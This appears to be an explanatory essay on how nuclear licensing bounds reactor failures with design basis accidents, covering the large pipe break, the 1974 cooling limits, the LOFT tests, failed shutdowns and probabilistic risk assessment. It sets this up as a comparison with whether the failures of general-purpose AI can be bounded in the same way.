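# Design basis accidents in nuclear licensing, and whether the failures of general-purpose AI can be bounded in the same way

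## How a reactor licence uses a list of postulated accidents

A design basis accident is a postulated accident that a nuclear plant must be able to withstand while keeping the public safe. Regulators base licensing decisions partly on a list of such accidents. The applicant calculates how the plant would respond to each one and shows that pressures, temperatures and radiation doses would stay within fixed limits. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews these calculations, as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did until 1975. Regulators left some accidents off the list because they judged them too improbable, but separate rules cover a few of those.

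### Why a reactor stays dangerous after shutdown

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. The fragments, called fission products, are strongly radioactive, and some are gases or vapours that wind can carry a long way. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep it going, but the fission products already in the fuel keep decaying and producing heat. This heat starts at a few per cent of full power and falls over the following hours and days. In a large reactor, it is still enough to melt the fuel without cooling.

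Three barriers separate the fission products from the public. The first is the cladding, the sealed metal tubes that hold the fuel. The second is the vessel and piping that hold the tubes and the cooling water under pressure. The third is the containment, a steel or concrete structure around the other two that should hold in whatever escapes from them.

Engineers call this layering defence in depth. It uses several independent protections so that the loss of one does not by itself expose the public. In the debates of the 1960s, Clifford Beck of the AEC spoke of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective" (quoted in Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Independence matters because one shared cause, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, can make several supposedly independent parts fail. Such a common-cause failure can disable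 two or three layers together.

### From one worst accident to a list

The earliest reactor reviews were improvised. Edward Teller, the physicist who chaired the AEC's Reactor Safeguards Committee from 1947 to 1949, described the procedure in a passage included in the NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). The committee asked the planner of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and design against it. Members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they found a plausible mishap that the planner had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate.

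Distance provided much of the remaining protection, since the large government reactors stood on remote sites. Commercial reactors had to be nearer their customers. During the 1950s designers began to enclose reactors in containment structures, and regulators had to decide how much distance a good containment could replace. *Controlling the Atom*, a history by Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker, describes the dilemma. Planning for the worst conceivable accident would have restricted reactors to sites hundreds of miles from any town, while assuming that engineers had provided effective safeguards against every such accident would have allowed reactors anywhere. Regulators took a middle course, planning for what they called the maximum credible accident.

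The maximum credible accident was the accident, starting from one equipment failure or operating error, that would release the most hazardous quantity of fission products. No other credible accident could have worse consequences. For water-cooled reactors, it was the complete rupture of a large coolant pipe. The water flashes to steam, the fuel melts, and part of the radioactive inventory escapes into the containment, which stays intact but leaks slowly. In 1960 AEC staff and the committee agreed to assume that nearly 16 per cent of the fission products reach the containment, which leaks 0.1 per cent a day.

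The staff could use the leak to calculate doses, and the doses to calculate a distance. Parillo (2019), in *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria*, traces the origin of the dose limits that the AEC adopted in 1962. A person standing for two hours at the edge of the owner's exclusion area could receive at most 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. The same limits applied to a person at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone for the whole accident. The whole-body limit came from a once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers. Parillo, an NRC engineer who was petitioning as an individual to change the limits, calls the thyroid limit "somewhat arbitrary" because the radiation standards of the time would have suggested about 150 rem.

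Arbitrary numbers were still better than none. In 1958 the committee had reviewed a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota, for which the applicant calculated a thyroid dose of 4,800 rem at the boundary over eight hours. Mazuzan recounts that both the committee and the AEC staff thought accepting this figure might imply a standard that allowed far too high a dose. They recommended approval anyway, with conditions on the containment and on buying more land.

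The maximum credible accident was used to decide how far from a reactor people should live. Engineers use a list of design basis accidents to decide how large the pumps, valves and power supplies must be, since no single accident can determine that for every system. In 1966 the AEC published a list of example accidents for applicants to analyse. The first Standard Review Plan, a manual for the staff who review applications, followed in 1975. The current manual is guidance, so an applicant may depart from it but must identify and justify the differences.

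### How the analysis works

Chapter 15 of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2007) explains the reasoning. An applicant starts by choosing initiating events, which are the first disturbances that could lead to an accident, such as a pipe break or a loss of power. Reviewers check that the selection covers a "sufficiently broad spectrum". They want completeness, meaning that the list leaves out no important failure. Later calculations cannot make an incomplete list complete, so in its 2026 guidance the NRC asks designers to begin their search without a ready-made list.

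The applicant then sorts the events by how often they are expected to occur. An anticipated operational occurrence is a disturbance expected at least once in a plant's life, such as a turbine trip, in which the turbine shuts itself off. A postulated accident is one not expected during the plant's life, such as the rupture of the largest coolant pipe. How much damage is tolerable depends on the category. NRC reviewers treat risk as frequency multiplied by consequence and want it to be roughly equal across the list, so frequent events must do almost no harm, while rare ones may do more.

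Regulators exclude some events, called beyond-design-basis events, from the design basis because they judged them too rare or to involve too many failures. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2023), a draft revision, explains that operating experience led the agency to regulate a few of these separately, and that analysts usually study them with best-estimate inputs rather than pessimistic ones. One such event is a station blackout, the loss of a plant's normal and emergency alternating-current supplies. Federal regulations (eCFR) require a plant to keep its core cooled through a blackout of a specified length, which depends on how reliable the emergency generators are, how often the grid is likely to fail and how long it would take to restore.

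The next step is to group the accidents by physical effect. The seven groups below are those in Chapter 15, and the examples come from that chapter's contents page in the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*. The "secondary system" is the separate water circuit that, in many plants, takes heat from the reactor's coolant and makes steam for the turbine.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
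|---|---|---|
| Increase in heat removal by the secondary system | The coolant returns too cold, which can raise reactor power | A steam pipe breaks |
| Decrease in heat removal by the secondary system | Heat builds up and pressure rises | The turbine trips |
| Decrease in coolant flow | Water passes the fuel too slowly | A coolant pump seizes |
| Reactivity and power distribution anomalies | The chain reaction speeds up or becomes uneven | Pressure ejects a control rod |
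| Increase in coolant inventory | Too much water enters the reactor system | Emergency cooling starts when nobody needs it |
| Decrease in coolant inventory | The reactor loses water | A coolant pipe breaks |
| Release from a subsystem or component | Radioactivity escapes from equipment other than the reactor | A crane drops a cask of spent fuel |

Grouping lets the analyst look for a bounding case, whose consequences are at least as bad as those of every other case in its group. If a valve that closes faster produces a higher pressure, the analyst can study the fastest closure and skip the slower ones. One event may need several bounding cases. For a turbine trip, the starting conditions that give the highest pressure in the coolant system differ from those that bring the fuel closest to overheating. NRC reviewers accept comparisons between expected disturbances in the same group fairly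 readily, but they demand much more justification for a claim that an event in one group covers an accident in another.

The method depends mainly on letting a short list of accidents stand in for a very long one. This is possible because nearly all the ways a plant can go wrong threaten the barriers through a few physical quantities, such as pressure, temperature, water flow and reactor power. Engineers know a good deal about how these quantities affect one another, so they can argue that one accident is worse than another without calculating both.

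The analyst then calculates the bounding case with pessimistic assumptions. The plant starts at an unfavourable point within its permitted operating range, instruments respond after their longest expected delay, and in general only equipment that meets safety-grade standards is assumed to help. The analyst also applies the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to do its job even after any one of its components fails, and chooses the failure with the worst consequences. If two emergency pumps could supply water, for instance, the analyst assumes that one of them does not start. In the international wording, the single failure includes any further failures it causes, as Bašić and Vrbanić (2016) explain in *International Context Regarding Application Of Single Failure Criterion (SCF) For New Reactors*.

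A 1965 draft of the AEC's general design criteria applied the criterion to the reactor protection system and to control rod malfunctions. Wellock reports that the 1967 draft extended it to electric power, decay heat removal, and the cooling of the core and containment. The criterion works well against random breakdowns, because a second pump can take over when the first fails, but it offers much less protection against a common-cause failure, which disables both pumps.

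The results must stay within limits fixed in advance. For an expected disturbance, pressure must stay below 110 per cent of the design value. In the most common type of reactor there must also be a 95 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence, that the fuel does not become blanketed in steam and overheat. The disturbance must also not turn into an accident on its own. For a postulated accident, the NRC allows some fuel to fail, provided that doses beyond the site stay within the guidelines and the accident does not disable the systems needed to deal with it. Accidents in which the reactor loses its coolant have further limits, chiefly on the temperature and oxidation of the cladding.

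Finally, the assumptions in the analysis become operating rules, so that operators must keep the plant within the conditions analysed. If the analysis assumed a maximum water temperature at the start of the accident, operators may not run the reactor above it. If it assumed an automatic shutdown at a certain pressure, the licence requires the shutdown to be set to trigger at that pressure.

This process aims to establish a bounded failure envelope, which is a set of failures that analysts have shown to be tolerable, with good reason to think that any failure outside it is impossible or very improbable. The calculations support the claim that failures inside the envelope are tolerable, but the claim about failures outside it depends on the choice of initiating events and on what is judged "credible".

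### What "credible" means

"Credible" was partly a statement about probability, but regulators also used the word to decide what a plant had to be built for. According to the NRC, Beck conceded in 1959 that it was "inherently impossible to give an objective definition" of a credible accident. He added that nobody could be entirely sure of having examined every potential accident, though he thought searching for them often made a plant safer.

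The probability estimates were weak from the start. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a loss of coolant, combined with failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment, could kill 3,400 people. The AEC polled experts, put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that no one knew the real figure or ever would. Regulators also accepted that accidents worse than the credible one were possible. Parillo quotes a 1961 AEC proposal that aimed, among other things, to keep deaths below a "catastrophic" number if an accident "not normally considered credible" took place. Several commenters objected to the wording, and the final rule left it out but kept a minimum distance to large towns, partly to protect against accidents worse than the postulated one.

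Design choices could also change whether an accident counted as credible. In 1966 experts realised that a molten core in the new, larger reactors might breach the containment. An AEC task force then backed the industry's answer, which Wellock describes as making emergency cooling so redundant and reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible. That may well have been sensible, but it meant that the containment no longer had to cope with every meltdown, and that the judgement of "not credible" depended on how reliable the cooling system was.

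### Accidents and natural hazards

NRC guidance names external events and natural phenomena, such as earthquakes, floods and storms, separately from design basis accidents. An analyst can check whether a list of accidents includes a pipe break, but for a flood the designer has to pick a value on a continuous scale, such as a water height, and build the plant to withstand it. Under US regulations, designers start from the most severe event in the historical record for the site and its surroundings, then add a margin because the record is short and imprecise. The design basis can therefore be inadequate either because the list omits an accident or because the design value for a listed hazard is too low.

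### General-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI system is a learned system, such as a large language model, that can do many kinds of task its developer did not individually specify. Developers choose a network with a very large number of adjustable values, then train it by altering those values step by step until its outputs match examples or score well on some measure. This process does not produce a detailed specification of the system's behaviour, which an analyst would need to work out how the system could depart from it. A reactor analyst has a drawing of the pipes, a few physical quantities that nearly all damage must involve, and a licence that requires the plant to stay within the conditions assumed in the calculation. The nuclear and AI cases that follow test how much of the method depends on having those things, and whether anyone can bound the failures of a system that may lack them.

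## The large pipe break: one design basis accident worked through

Engineers use the rupture of the largest coolant pipe, once called the maximum credible accident, to decide how much emergency cooling a plant needs. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a loss-of-coolant accident as a hypothetical pipe break that drains the reactor faster than its normal make-up system can replace the water. The definition covers breaks of every size up to the double-ended rupture of the largest pipe, in which the pipe breaks completely in two and coolant pours from both ends.

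This example uses a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, with a thermal power of 3,000 MW and an electrical output of roughly 1,000 MW. Its coolant circulates at around 300 °C, and a pressure of about 155 atmospheres keeps it liquid.

### From the break to long-term cooling

When the pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and much of the water flashes to steam. Engineers call this stage blowdown, and in a large break it lasts roughly 20 to 30 seconds. The chain reaction stops almost at once, even if no control rod moves, because it needs liquid water to slow the neutrons down. The surface of the fuel still gets hotter. During operation the centre of a fuel pellet is many hundreds of degrees hotter than the cladding around it, and once steam has replaced the water, this stored heat spreads outwards faster than the steam can carry it away.

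The emergency pumps contribute little during blowdown. Analysts assume that the plant has lost grid power, so the pumps have no power until diesel generators start, which takes about ten seconds, and they need more time to reach full flow. The first emergency water comes from accumulators, tanks of water under compressed nitrogen. Their valves open without power or a signal once the reactor's pressure drops below that of the tanks, at around 40 atmospheres. The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and keeps the chain reaction from restarting.

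To reach the core, this water has to run down the downcomer, a ring-shaped gap between the core and the vessel wall. Steam rushing up the gap can sweep the water around the vessel and out of the break. When the steam flow weakens, the water falls to the bottom and fills the space below the core. This stage, called refill, lasts about ten seconds, during which almost nothing cools the fuel.

Reflood begins when the water reaches the bottom of the fuel rods. The low-pressure pumps, which move a lot of water but cannot push it against high pressure, take over as the accumulators empty. Water boils violently where it touches the hot cladding, and the mixture of steam and droplets cools the upper part of the rods before the water level gets there. If the break is on the cold side of the reactor, between the steam generators and the vessel, steam from the core has to pass through the steam generators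 to reach it, and the pressure that builds up above the core slows the rising water. In pessimistic calculations the cladding usually reaches its highest temperature during reflood, and water covers the core again within minutes.

At first the pumps draw on a large storage tank. When the tank runs low, they switch to the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment, which passes through heat exchangers and back to the core for as long as the fuel needs cooling. The main worry by then is debris, because the escaping jet can strip insulation from nearby pipes and the fragments can clog the screens in front of the pumps. A proposed NRC rule in the Federal Register (2014) covered debris and new findings about the cladding.

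### How much heat the pumps must remove

As a rule of thumb, decay heat after a long run at steady power is about 6.5 per cent of full power just after shutdown and about 1.5 per cent an hour later. For a 3,000 MW reactor, that is 195 MW and then 45 MW.

A standard approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, provides a check:

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. If the reactor had run for a year, T is about 31.5 million. One hour after shutdown, t is 3,600, the first term is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. Multiplying the difference by 0.066 gives P/P₀ = 0.0107, so the decay heat is about 1.07% of the power before shutdown, or about 32 MW.

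Boiling a kilogram of water at atmospheric pressure takes about 2.26 MJ. Dividing the heat released each second by this figure gives the mass of water that boils away each second, which is also the flow needed to replace it.

| Time after shutdown | Rule of thumb | Way–Wigner formula | Water boiled, using the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 195 MW | 192 MW | 86 kg/s |
| One hour | 45 MW | 32 MW | 20 kg/s |
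| One day | 12 MW | 14 MW | 6 kg/s |

The formula is a rough fit meant for times beyond about the first ten seconds, so its close agreement at one second is partly luck. It is too low at one hour partly because it omits the decay of heavy elements, such as neptunium, that form when uranium captures neutrons, so the higher figure is the sensible one to design for. That figure is slightly pessimistic because it leaves out the heat needed to bring cold water to the boil.

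Twenty kilograms a second is about 1,200 litres a minute, which a large fire engine could pump at low pressure. A single low-pressure emergency pump in a big plant typically delivers several times as much. Engineers size the equipment mainly for refill and reflood, when the water must also fill the vessel and absorb the heat stored in the fuel and metal.

This analysis is tractable because physics limits how much cooling the core can need. Decay heat depends on fissions that have already happened, so no broken pipe, stuck valve or operator error can increase it afterwards, and the licence limits the reactor's power before the accident. The vessel has a known volume, and the stored heat depends on known temperatures. An analyst can therefore know roughly how much water the core could require without foreseeing how the accident started.

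The ceiling holds only if the cladding stays cool enough, because the cladding's zirconium alloy reacts with steam and releases heat. The reaction is negligible at normal temperatures but speeds up steeply as the metal gets hotter. In a badly overheated core, it can produce more heat than radioactive decay does.

### The five limits

The calculated accident must meet five criteria, which the AEC published in January 1974 and engineers know by their section number, 10 CFR 50.46.

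| Quantity | Limit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) | Hotter cladding becomes brittle sooner and reacts faster with steam |
| Oxidation of the cladding | 17 per cent of its thickness at any point | Heavily oxidised cladding can shatter when water cools it suddenly |
| Hydrogen from the reaction with steam | 1 per cent of what all the cladding around the fuel could produce | Hydrogen can burn or explode in the containment |
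| Shape of the core | Still possible to cool | Water must be able to reach the fuel |
| Long-term cooling | Temperature kept acceptably low for as long as decay heat requires | The fuel goes on producing heat after reflood |

The first two limits, on temperature and oxidation, matter mostly because they help meet the fourth criterion, that the core can still be cooled. NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) explains that preventing brittle failure keeps the fuel standing in separate rods, which are easier to cool than a pile of rubble. An Idaho National Laboratory paper, *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026), likewise describes both limits as surrogates for a coolable core. Temperature and oxidation are much easier to calculate than the way a damaged core would crumble. But the limits protect the core only against the kinds of damage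 that researchers knew about when they chose them.

### Would the water reach the core?

At the start of the 1970s, there was little experimental evidence that emergency cooling would work in a large break. The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid-Test facility (LOFT), since the early 1960s. According to *Seventies*, an online history of reactor safety research, the project suffered from weak management and design changes, and the AEC diverted money from it to fast-breeder reactors.

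In early 1971 researchers in Idaho ran a much smaller experiment called Semiscale. They heated a nine-inch simulated core electrically, let the coolant escape and injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel held the water back, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core.

This was alarming, but it was weak evidence about a power reactor. In a small vessel, the downcomer is narrow and has a lot of hot metal for the amount of water flowing through it, and both features exaggerate the effect of steam. But the AEC had no large-scale test to compare with the result. It had also come to rely on emergency cooling to rule out a meltdown as a credible accident, so doubt about the cooling also weakened the case for the containment.

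In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria, which included a temperature limit of 2,300 °F and in effect capped the heat some reactors could generate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, attacked the criteria as inadequate. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's reservations but were not as alarmed. A licensing board then announced that it lacked the information to approve new applications. The agency was in an awkward position because Congress had made it responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power (Walker, 1992, *Containing the Atom*).

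The AEC opened hearings in early 1972. They took up 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 °F and came with a set of calculation rules known as Appendix K. Nobody could yet say how much of the emergency water would get through, so the AEC had analysts assume unfavourable answers:

- The reactor starts at 102 per cent of its licensed power, to allow for errors in measuring it.
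- Decay heat is 20 per cent higher than in the draft industry standard of 1971, and the reactor is treated as if it had been running for ever.
- In a cold-side break, all emergency water injected while steam is still sweeping it out counts as lost.
- Once steam has blanketed the cladding during blowdown, the analyst may not assume that water wets it again before reflood.

In the worked example, the first two rules alone would raise the heat at one hour from 45 MW to about 55 MW. The third rule applies the worst reading of Semiscale to every plant.

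### What the large tests found

LOFT was a working 50 MW reactor, with coolant volumes and flow areas scaled down from a 3,000 MW plant in proportion to power. Researchers ran its first nuclear large-break test in December 1978, nearly five years after the AEC adopted the rule. The cladding peaked at about 960 °F (516 °C). Earlier calculations had overestimated this temperature because they did not predict that water would wet the fuel again during blowdown. In a second test in 1979, at higher power, the cladding reached about 1,185 °F (641 °C). In a third in 1982, the experimenters made the coolant pumps slow down unusually fast, which suppressed the early rewetting, and the cladding reached about 1,480 °F (805 °C).

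Licensing calculations give much higher temperatures. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the analysis on file in 2007 gave 2,110 °F (1,154 °C) for the worst break. The LOFT and Palo Verde results are not directly comparable, because LOFT had much shorter fuel rods and Palo Verde's figure includes all the pessimistic assumptions. Some engineers also suspected that the thermocouples welded to the outside of LOFT's cladding had acted as cooling fins and helped the rods rewet early. The tests are therefore better evidence that Appendix K overestimates temperatures than evidence for any particular temperature.

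Semiscale's main finding held only partly at full scale. In the 1980s German engineers tested how emergency water flowed in a full-size vessel at the Upper Plenum Test Facility in Mannheim. Water entering near the break still tended to escape, but water entering on the far side fell down the downcomer much more readily than small-scale results had suggested. The critics of 1971 were right that the AEC lacked proof, but the system they doubted later performed better than the licensing calculations assumed.

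### Finding the worst case

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an applicant must analyse more than the biggest break. The calculations must cover enough sizes, locations and other properties to give assurance that they include the most severe accidents.

Analysts begin with the location, since a break on the cold side lets emergency water escape before it reaches the core. They then vary the size. For large breaks, Appendix K requires them to repeat the calculation with at least three values, spanning 0.6 to 1.0, of a discharge coefficient that scales how fast coolant leaves the opening. If the calculated temperature is still rising as the coefficient falls to its lowest value, they must try lower values until the temperature peaks. At Palo Verde, the break with a coefficient of 0.8 came closest to the oxidation limit, so a faster discharge would have been less severe.

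The reason is the direction of flow. A very large break on the cold side pulls coolant down through the core and out, cooling the fuel on its way. A somewhat smaller break pulls less strongly, while the still-spinning coolant pumps push water upwards. When the two effects roughly cancel out, the coolant in the core almost stops moving and the fuel keeps its stored heat.

Small breaks are difficult because pressure falls slowly and may stay too high for the accumulators or the low-pressure pumps to inject water. The core then depends on high-pressure pumps, which deliver far less water. Small breaks are also more frequent than large ones, and later risk studies found that they contributed more to the overall danger.

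For each break, the analyst also looks for the most damaging single failure. Losing one low-pressure pump while every spray keeps running may give hotter cladding than losing a diesel generator, even though losing the generator disables a whole set of pumps. The diesel generator also powers sprays and fans that cool the containment, and a cooler containment can be a disadvantage during reflood. Its lower pressure makes steam bulkier and harder to push through the steam generators, so the water rises more slowly. Whichever failure the analyst chooses, Appendix K requires the analysis to assume that all the equipment that lowers containment pressure is working.

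An analyst relying on intuition would have picked the wrong case in both these examples. The search succeeds because a fixed design leaves few enough alternatives for the analyst to try them.

### Why a few calculations can cover the rest

A pipe can break in infinitely many ways, but analysts calculate only a few dozen. They can trust those cases to represent the breaks in between partly because the range of break sizes is bounded. A main coolant pipe about 0.7 m across has a cross-section of 0.38 m². A double-ended break opens that area on both sides, about 0.77 m² in total, which is the most that any break of that pipe can expose.

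Conservation of mass, momentum and energy governs the flow throughout the range of break sizes. A slightly larger hole drains the reactor slightly faster, and in most of the range the cladding temperature changes only slightly too. Analysts can usually tell from the design where behaviour will change abruptly. The accumulators open at a known pressure and the pumps can inject only below another, so analysts run extra calculations around those points and around the highest temperature found so far. This argument requires a measurable quantity to vary and a reason to expect nearby values to give similar results. A later section covers whether AI systems meet either condition.

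Since 1988 applicants have been able to use a realistic model instead of Appendix K, as long as they estimate its uncertainty and show with high probability that the plant meets the limits. Analysts commonly do this by running the model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random. If an analyst makes 59 runs, the chance that all of them fall below the 95th percentile of possible temperatures is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8 per cent. The analyst can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the hottest run is at least as hot as 95 per cent of all possible outcomes. The number of runs needed does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain.

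Checking continues after approval. If errors or changes in the model shift the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F, the plant's owner must report them to the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for reanalysis or other action.

Random sampling can account only for uncertainty about effects that are in the model, and researchers have since found several that the model left out. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in 2026, reviews nearly twenty years of cladding experiments that began in 1997. Cladding absorbs hydrogen as it corrodes in normal service, and the hydrogen makes it turn brittle sooner in an accident. As a result, the cladding may become brittle even if it stays within both the 2,200 °F and the 17 per cent limits.

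The analyses also leave out fuel that escapes from burst rods. Overheated cladding can balloon and burst while it is still ductile, but before 2006 researchers did not expect fuel particles to escape through the hole. That April, experimenters at the Halden reactor in Norway tested a piece of fuel that had been used well beyond what US licences allow. More than 40 per cent of it had turned almost to powder, and a large amount came out. In 2022 Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with limits on the share of rods that burst, set at 1 per cent in a small break and 10 per cent in a large one. The agency refused in 2025, saying those figures lacked adequate evidence. It agreed, however, that some fuel would escape in a real accident and that current analyses do not account for it. Based on its studies, it estimates that 1 to 3 per cent of the core would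 escape in a large break, which it considers too little to prevent cooling at the levels of fuel use now permitted.

That judgement may well be right, and the NRC also checks emergency cooling across the operating plants every year. But this is probably the most closely studied accident in the nuclear industry, and its model lacked a significant effect for more than thirty years. The pessimistic assumptions give some protection against such omissions, because a plant with several hundred degrees of margin can absorb a moderate unidentified error.

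### A proposal to move the largest breaks

The NRC now proposes to reduce that pessimism. Plants could choose to follow a new rule, 10 CFR 50.46a, that divides breaks at a "transition break size". Smaller breaks would keep their present treatment. Larger ones, up to the double-ended rupture, would become beyond-design-basis events. Plants would still have to show that they can cope with these larger breaks, but analysts could use normal operating conditions and count on equipment that is not safety-grade, and they would not have to assume a loss of grid power or a single failure.

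To set the dividing line, staff started with the break size expected once in 100,000 years of reactor operation, based on an expert panel's estimates. They then adjusted it upwards to allow for uncertainty and for causes the panel had not considered, such as severe earthquakes. Plants that opt in would also have to address the newer findings on brittle cladding. Guidance would give the 2,200 °F figure as an acceptable limit, though some cladding might need a lower one.

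The NRC expects the new treatment to eliminate or greatly reduce the calculated escape of fuel in large breaks. Most of that improvement would come from the less conservative assumptions, since the fuel would behave the same way. If the panel is right about how rare such breaks are, this is a reasonable trade, particularly where it lets a plant adapt its equipment to small breaks, which are more likely. But owners could also use the extra margin to raise a reactor's power, which the agency acknowledges could increase the overall risk. They would have to show that any increase in risk was acceptably small.

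The NRC issued the proposal on 1 July 2026. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to put a final version before the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that the agency called a separate rule, on reusing government test data, the first major change to its reactor regulations under the same presidential order. The five limits of 1974 were therefore still in force when the NRC finalised that rule, and the double-ended rupture was still a design basis accident.

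## Failed shutdown and Three Mile Island: accidents the list left out

A large pipe break stops the chain reaction by emptying the core of water. In most other disturbances the water remains, so the control rods have to stop the reaction. Engineers call the rapid insertion of the rods a scram. A routine disturbance in which the rods fail to go in is an anticipated transient without scram, or ATWS. The AEC's list of design basis accidents did not include ATWS.

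The NRC staff report *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978) describes how a failed shutdown could develop. Valves close in the steam lines, or the feedwater pumps stop, and the reactor loses its normal way of getting rid of heat. If it keeps running at high power, the pressure can rise enough to threaten the vessel, the pipes and the valves of the standby cooling systems. Unless power and pressure come down within a few minutes, the core can lose its water and melt.

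### One in a thousand, or one in 400 trillion

E. P. Epler, a consultant to the committee that advised the AEC on reactor safety, raised the problem in 1969. He estimated that a scram would fail about once in 1,000 demands. Each plant had a disturbance that required a scram about once a year, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect about one failed shutdown a year. The reactor maker General Electric (GE) put the chance of failure at 2.4 in 10¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. According to Wellock, the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer called this "nonsense", and experts in three countries gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

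Numbers as small as GE's come from multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. Suppose the rods stay out only if five parts all fail, and each part fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, all five coincide once in 10¹⁵ demands. Now suppose one in every hundred of a part's failures comes from a cause that disables all five. That cause alone defeats the system once in 100,000 demands, ten billion times as often, and adding a sixth part would hardly help. These figures are invented, but a gap as wide as the one between Epler and GE can easily arise this way.

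Epler could point to a real case at Kahl, a small West German plant with a shutdown system supplied by GE. Workers there had replaced all the scram relays and tested the new ones before restarting. An electric current held the relays' contacts closed, so cutting the current would open them and trigger a scram. But the manufacturer had not properly cured a protective coating, and over about two weeks, heat from the coils hardened it and stuck the contacts together in every relay. Workers discovered the failure during a routine test. This type of relay had a long and successful record. The trouble apparently began when the manufacturer moved its factory and the curing process changed slightly, a cause that a list of component failures would be unlikely to include.

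By 1978 the dispute was mostly about which operating experience to count.

| Estimate | Evidence | Failures per demand, at 50% confidence | Upper limit, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Power Research Institute | No failures in about 110,000 demands, many of them in naval reactors | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 77,000 |
| AEC staff, 1973 | Two failures in about 1,600 reactor-years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
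| NRC staff, 1978 | One failure in nearly 700 reactor-years | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

Even the estimate from the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' own research body, was more than a billion times GE's. The institute left Kahl out because the manufacturer had since corrected the fault. NRC staff replied with the example of a system that has ten hidden faults, each of which causes a failure once in 10,000 reactor-years. One of them will probably appear within the first 1,000 reactor-years, but correcting it lowers the failure rate by only 10 per cent. Nobody knew how many hidden faults a shutdown system had, or therefore how much correcting one would reduce its failure rate.

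Waiting for more experience would not settle the matter either, because plants would need 58,000 reactor-years without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million, even at 50 per cent confidence. Disturbances were also more common than Epler had assumed. Young plants had about ten a year, and the staff judged that about six of them would have serious consequences if the scram failed. They estimated that one of these serious disturbances would coincide with a failed scram about twice in 10,000 reactor-years, 200 times as often as the goal they proposed.

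### Farmer's objection

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, objected more generally that regulation by design basis accidents was arbitrary. He proposed analysing a spectrum of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences. He drew a limit curve on which larger releases of radioactive iodine had to be correspondingly rarer, and made it steeper for the largest releases because he believed people minded one large accident more than many small ones.

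Under Farmer's scheme, an accident slightly too rare to be "credible" would still count in judging the plant, whereas the AEC's list left it out. American regulators have kept a dividing line, and the NRC's 2026 licensing proposal would formally define design basis and beyond-design-basis events, with numerical thresholds in guidance.

Farmer's approach required probabilities that were difficult to obtain. In the mid-1960s one AEC contractor estimated that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgement, put the chance between one in 10⁸ and one in 10¹⁶. The AEC's regulatory staff considered these estimates useless.

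### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists accident sequences and estimates the frequency and consequences of each, using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to its causes.

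Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses grid power once every ten years. Two diesel generators should then start. If neither does, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can cool the core until the batteries that supply the pump's controls run down. Operators have until then to restore power.

The analyst needs a fault tree for "both generators fail". In this example that happens if generator A *and* generator B each break down on their own, *or* if one shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, disables both. If each generator breaks down once in 50 demands and a shared cause strikes once in 1,000, then:

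P(both fail) = (0.02 × 0.02) + 0.001 = 0.0014

A real fault tree continues down through valves, relays and maintenance errors until it reaches items with failure records. An analyst can use those records to estimate the reliability of a system that has never failed as a whole.

The result goes into the event tree. Suppose also that the steam-driven pump fails once in 20 demands, and that operators fail to restore power in time one time in ten.

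| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Power back in time? | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Not needed | Core stays cool | About 1 in 10 |
| Both fail | Works | Yes | Core stays cool | 1 in 8,400 |
| Both fail | Works | No | Core melts | 1 in 75,000 |
| Both fail | Fails | Too late | Core melts | 1 in 143,000 |

The third row, for example, is 0.1 × 0.0014 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.0000133 a year. Adding the two meltdown rows gives about one in 49,000 a year. In a full study the analyst would repeat this for every initiating event, then work out how much radioactivity each meltdown releases, where the wind carries it and how many people live there.

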